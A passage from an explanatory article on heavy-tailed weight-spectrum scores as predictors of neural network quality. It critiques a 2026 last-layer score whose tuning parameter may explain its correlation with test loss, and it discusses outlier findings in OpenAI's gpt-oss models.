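A more recent score follows test loss closely, but only with help from the test data. Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*, derive it from a statistical model of the last layer. Michael Mahoney, one of the founders of the theory behind WeightWatcher, is a co-author. Apart from a constant, the score is

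½ × λ × (average eigenvalue) − ½ × (average logarithm of the eigenvalues),

where λ is a setting that the user must choose. Lower scores should mean better models. Across published image classifiers the score had a rank correlation of −0.71 with accuracy, but it failed for vision transformers and for networks that use dropout, a method that randomly switches off units during training.

When Wilson and colleagues trained ResNet50 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the score tracked test loss with a correlation of 0.93, and a theoretical approximation to the score for very large layers reached 0.98. They set λ to one over the average eigenvalue at the epoch with the lowest test error. That choice may account for some of the correlation. If training only multiplied the layer's weights by a factor s relative to that epoch, the score would be ½s² − log s plus a constant. This is smallest at s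 = 1, the chosen epoch, whatever the network has learned. When they recomputed λ at every epoch instead, the correlation was poor. They acknowledge that using the score to stop training would require knowing λ in advance.

### Outliers in released language models

Prakash and Martin also ran WeightWatcher on gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two open-weight language models that OpenAI released in 2025. Both had many shuffled outliers and an unusual number of layers with an exponent below 2.

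Nobody has tied these findings to worse performance. The models have not gone through a controlled collapse like that of the small networks, and the outliers might be harmless or useful. Prakash and Martin describe the result as screening evidence and advise against using outlier counts as a general score for quality, overfitting or safety. They didn't apply their influence score to the gpt-oss models, although it needs only random strings of tokens. Removing the most influential outliers and running ordinary benchmarks would show whether they do harm, without requiring OpenAI's training data.
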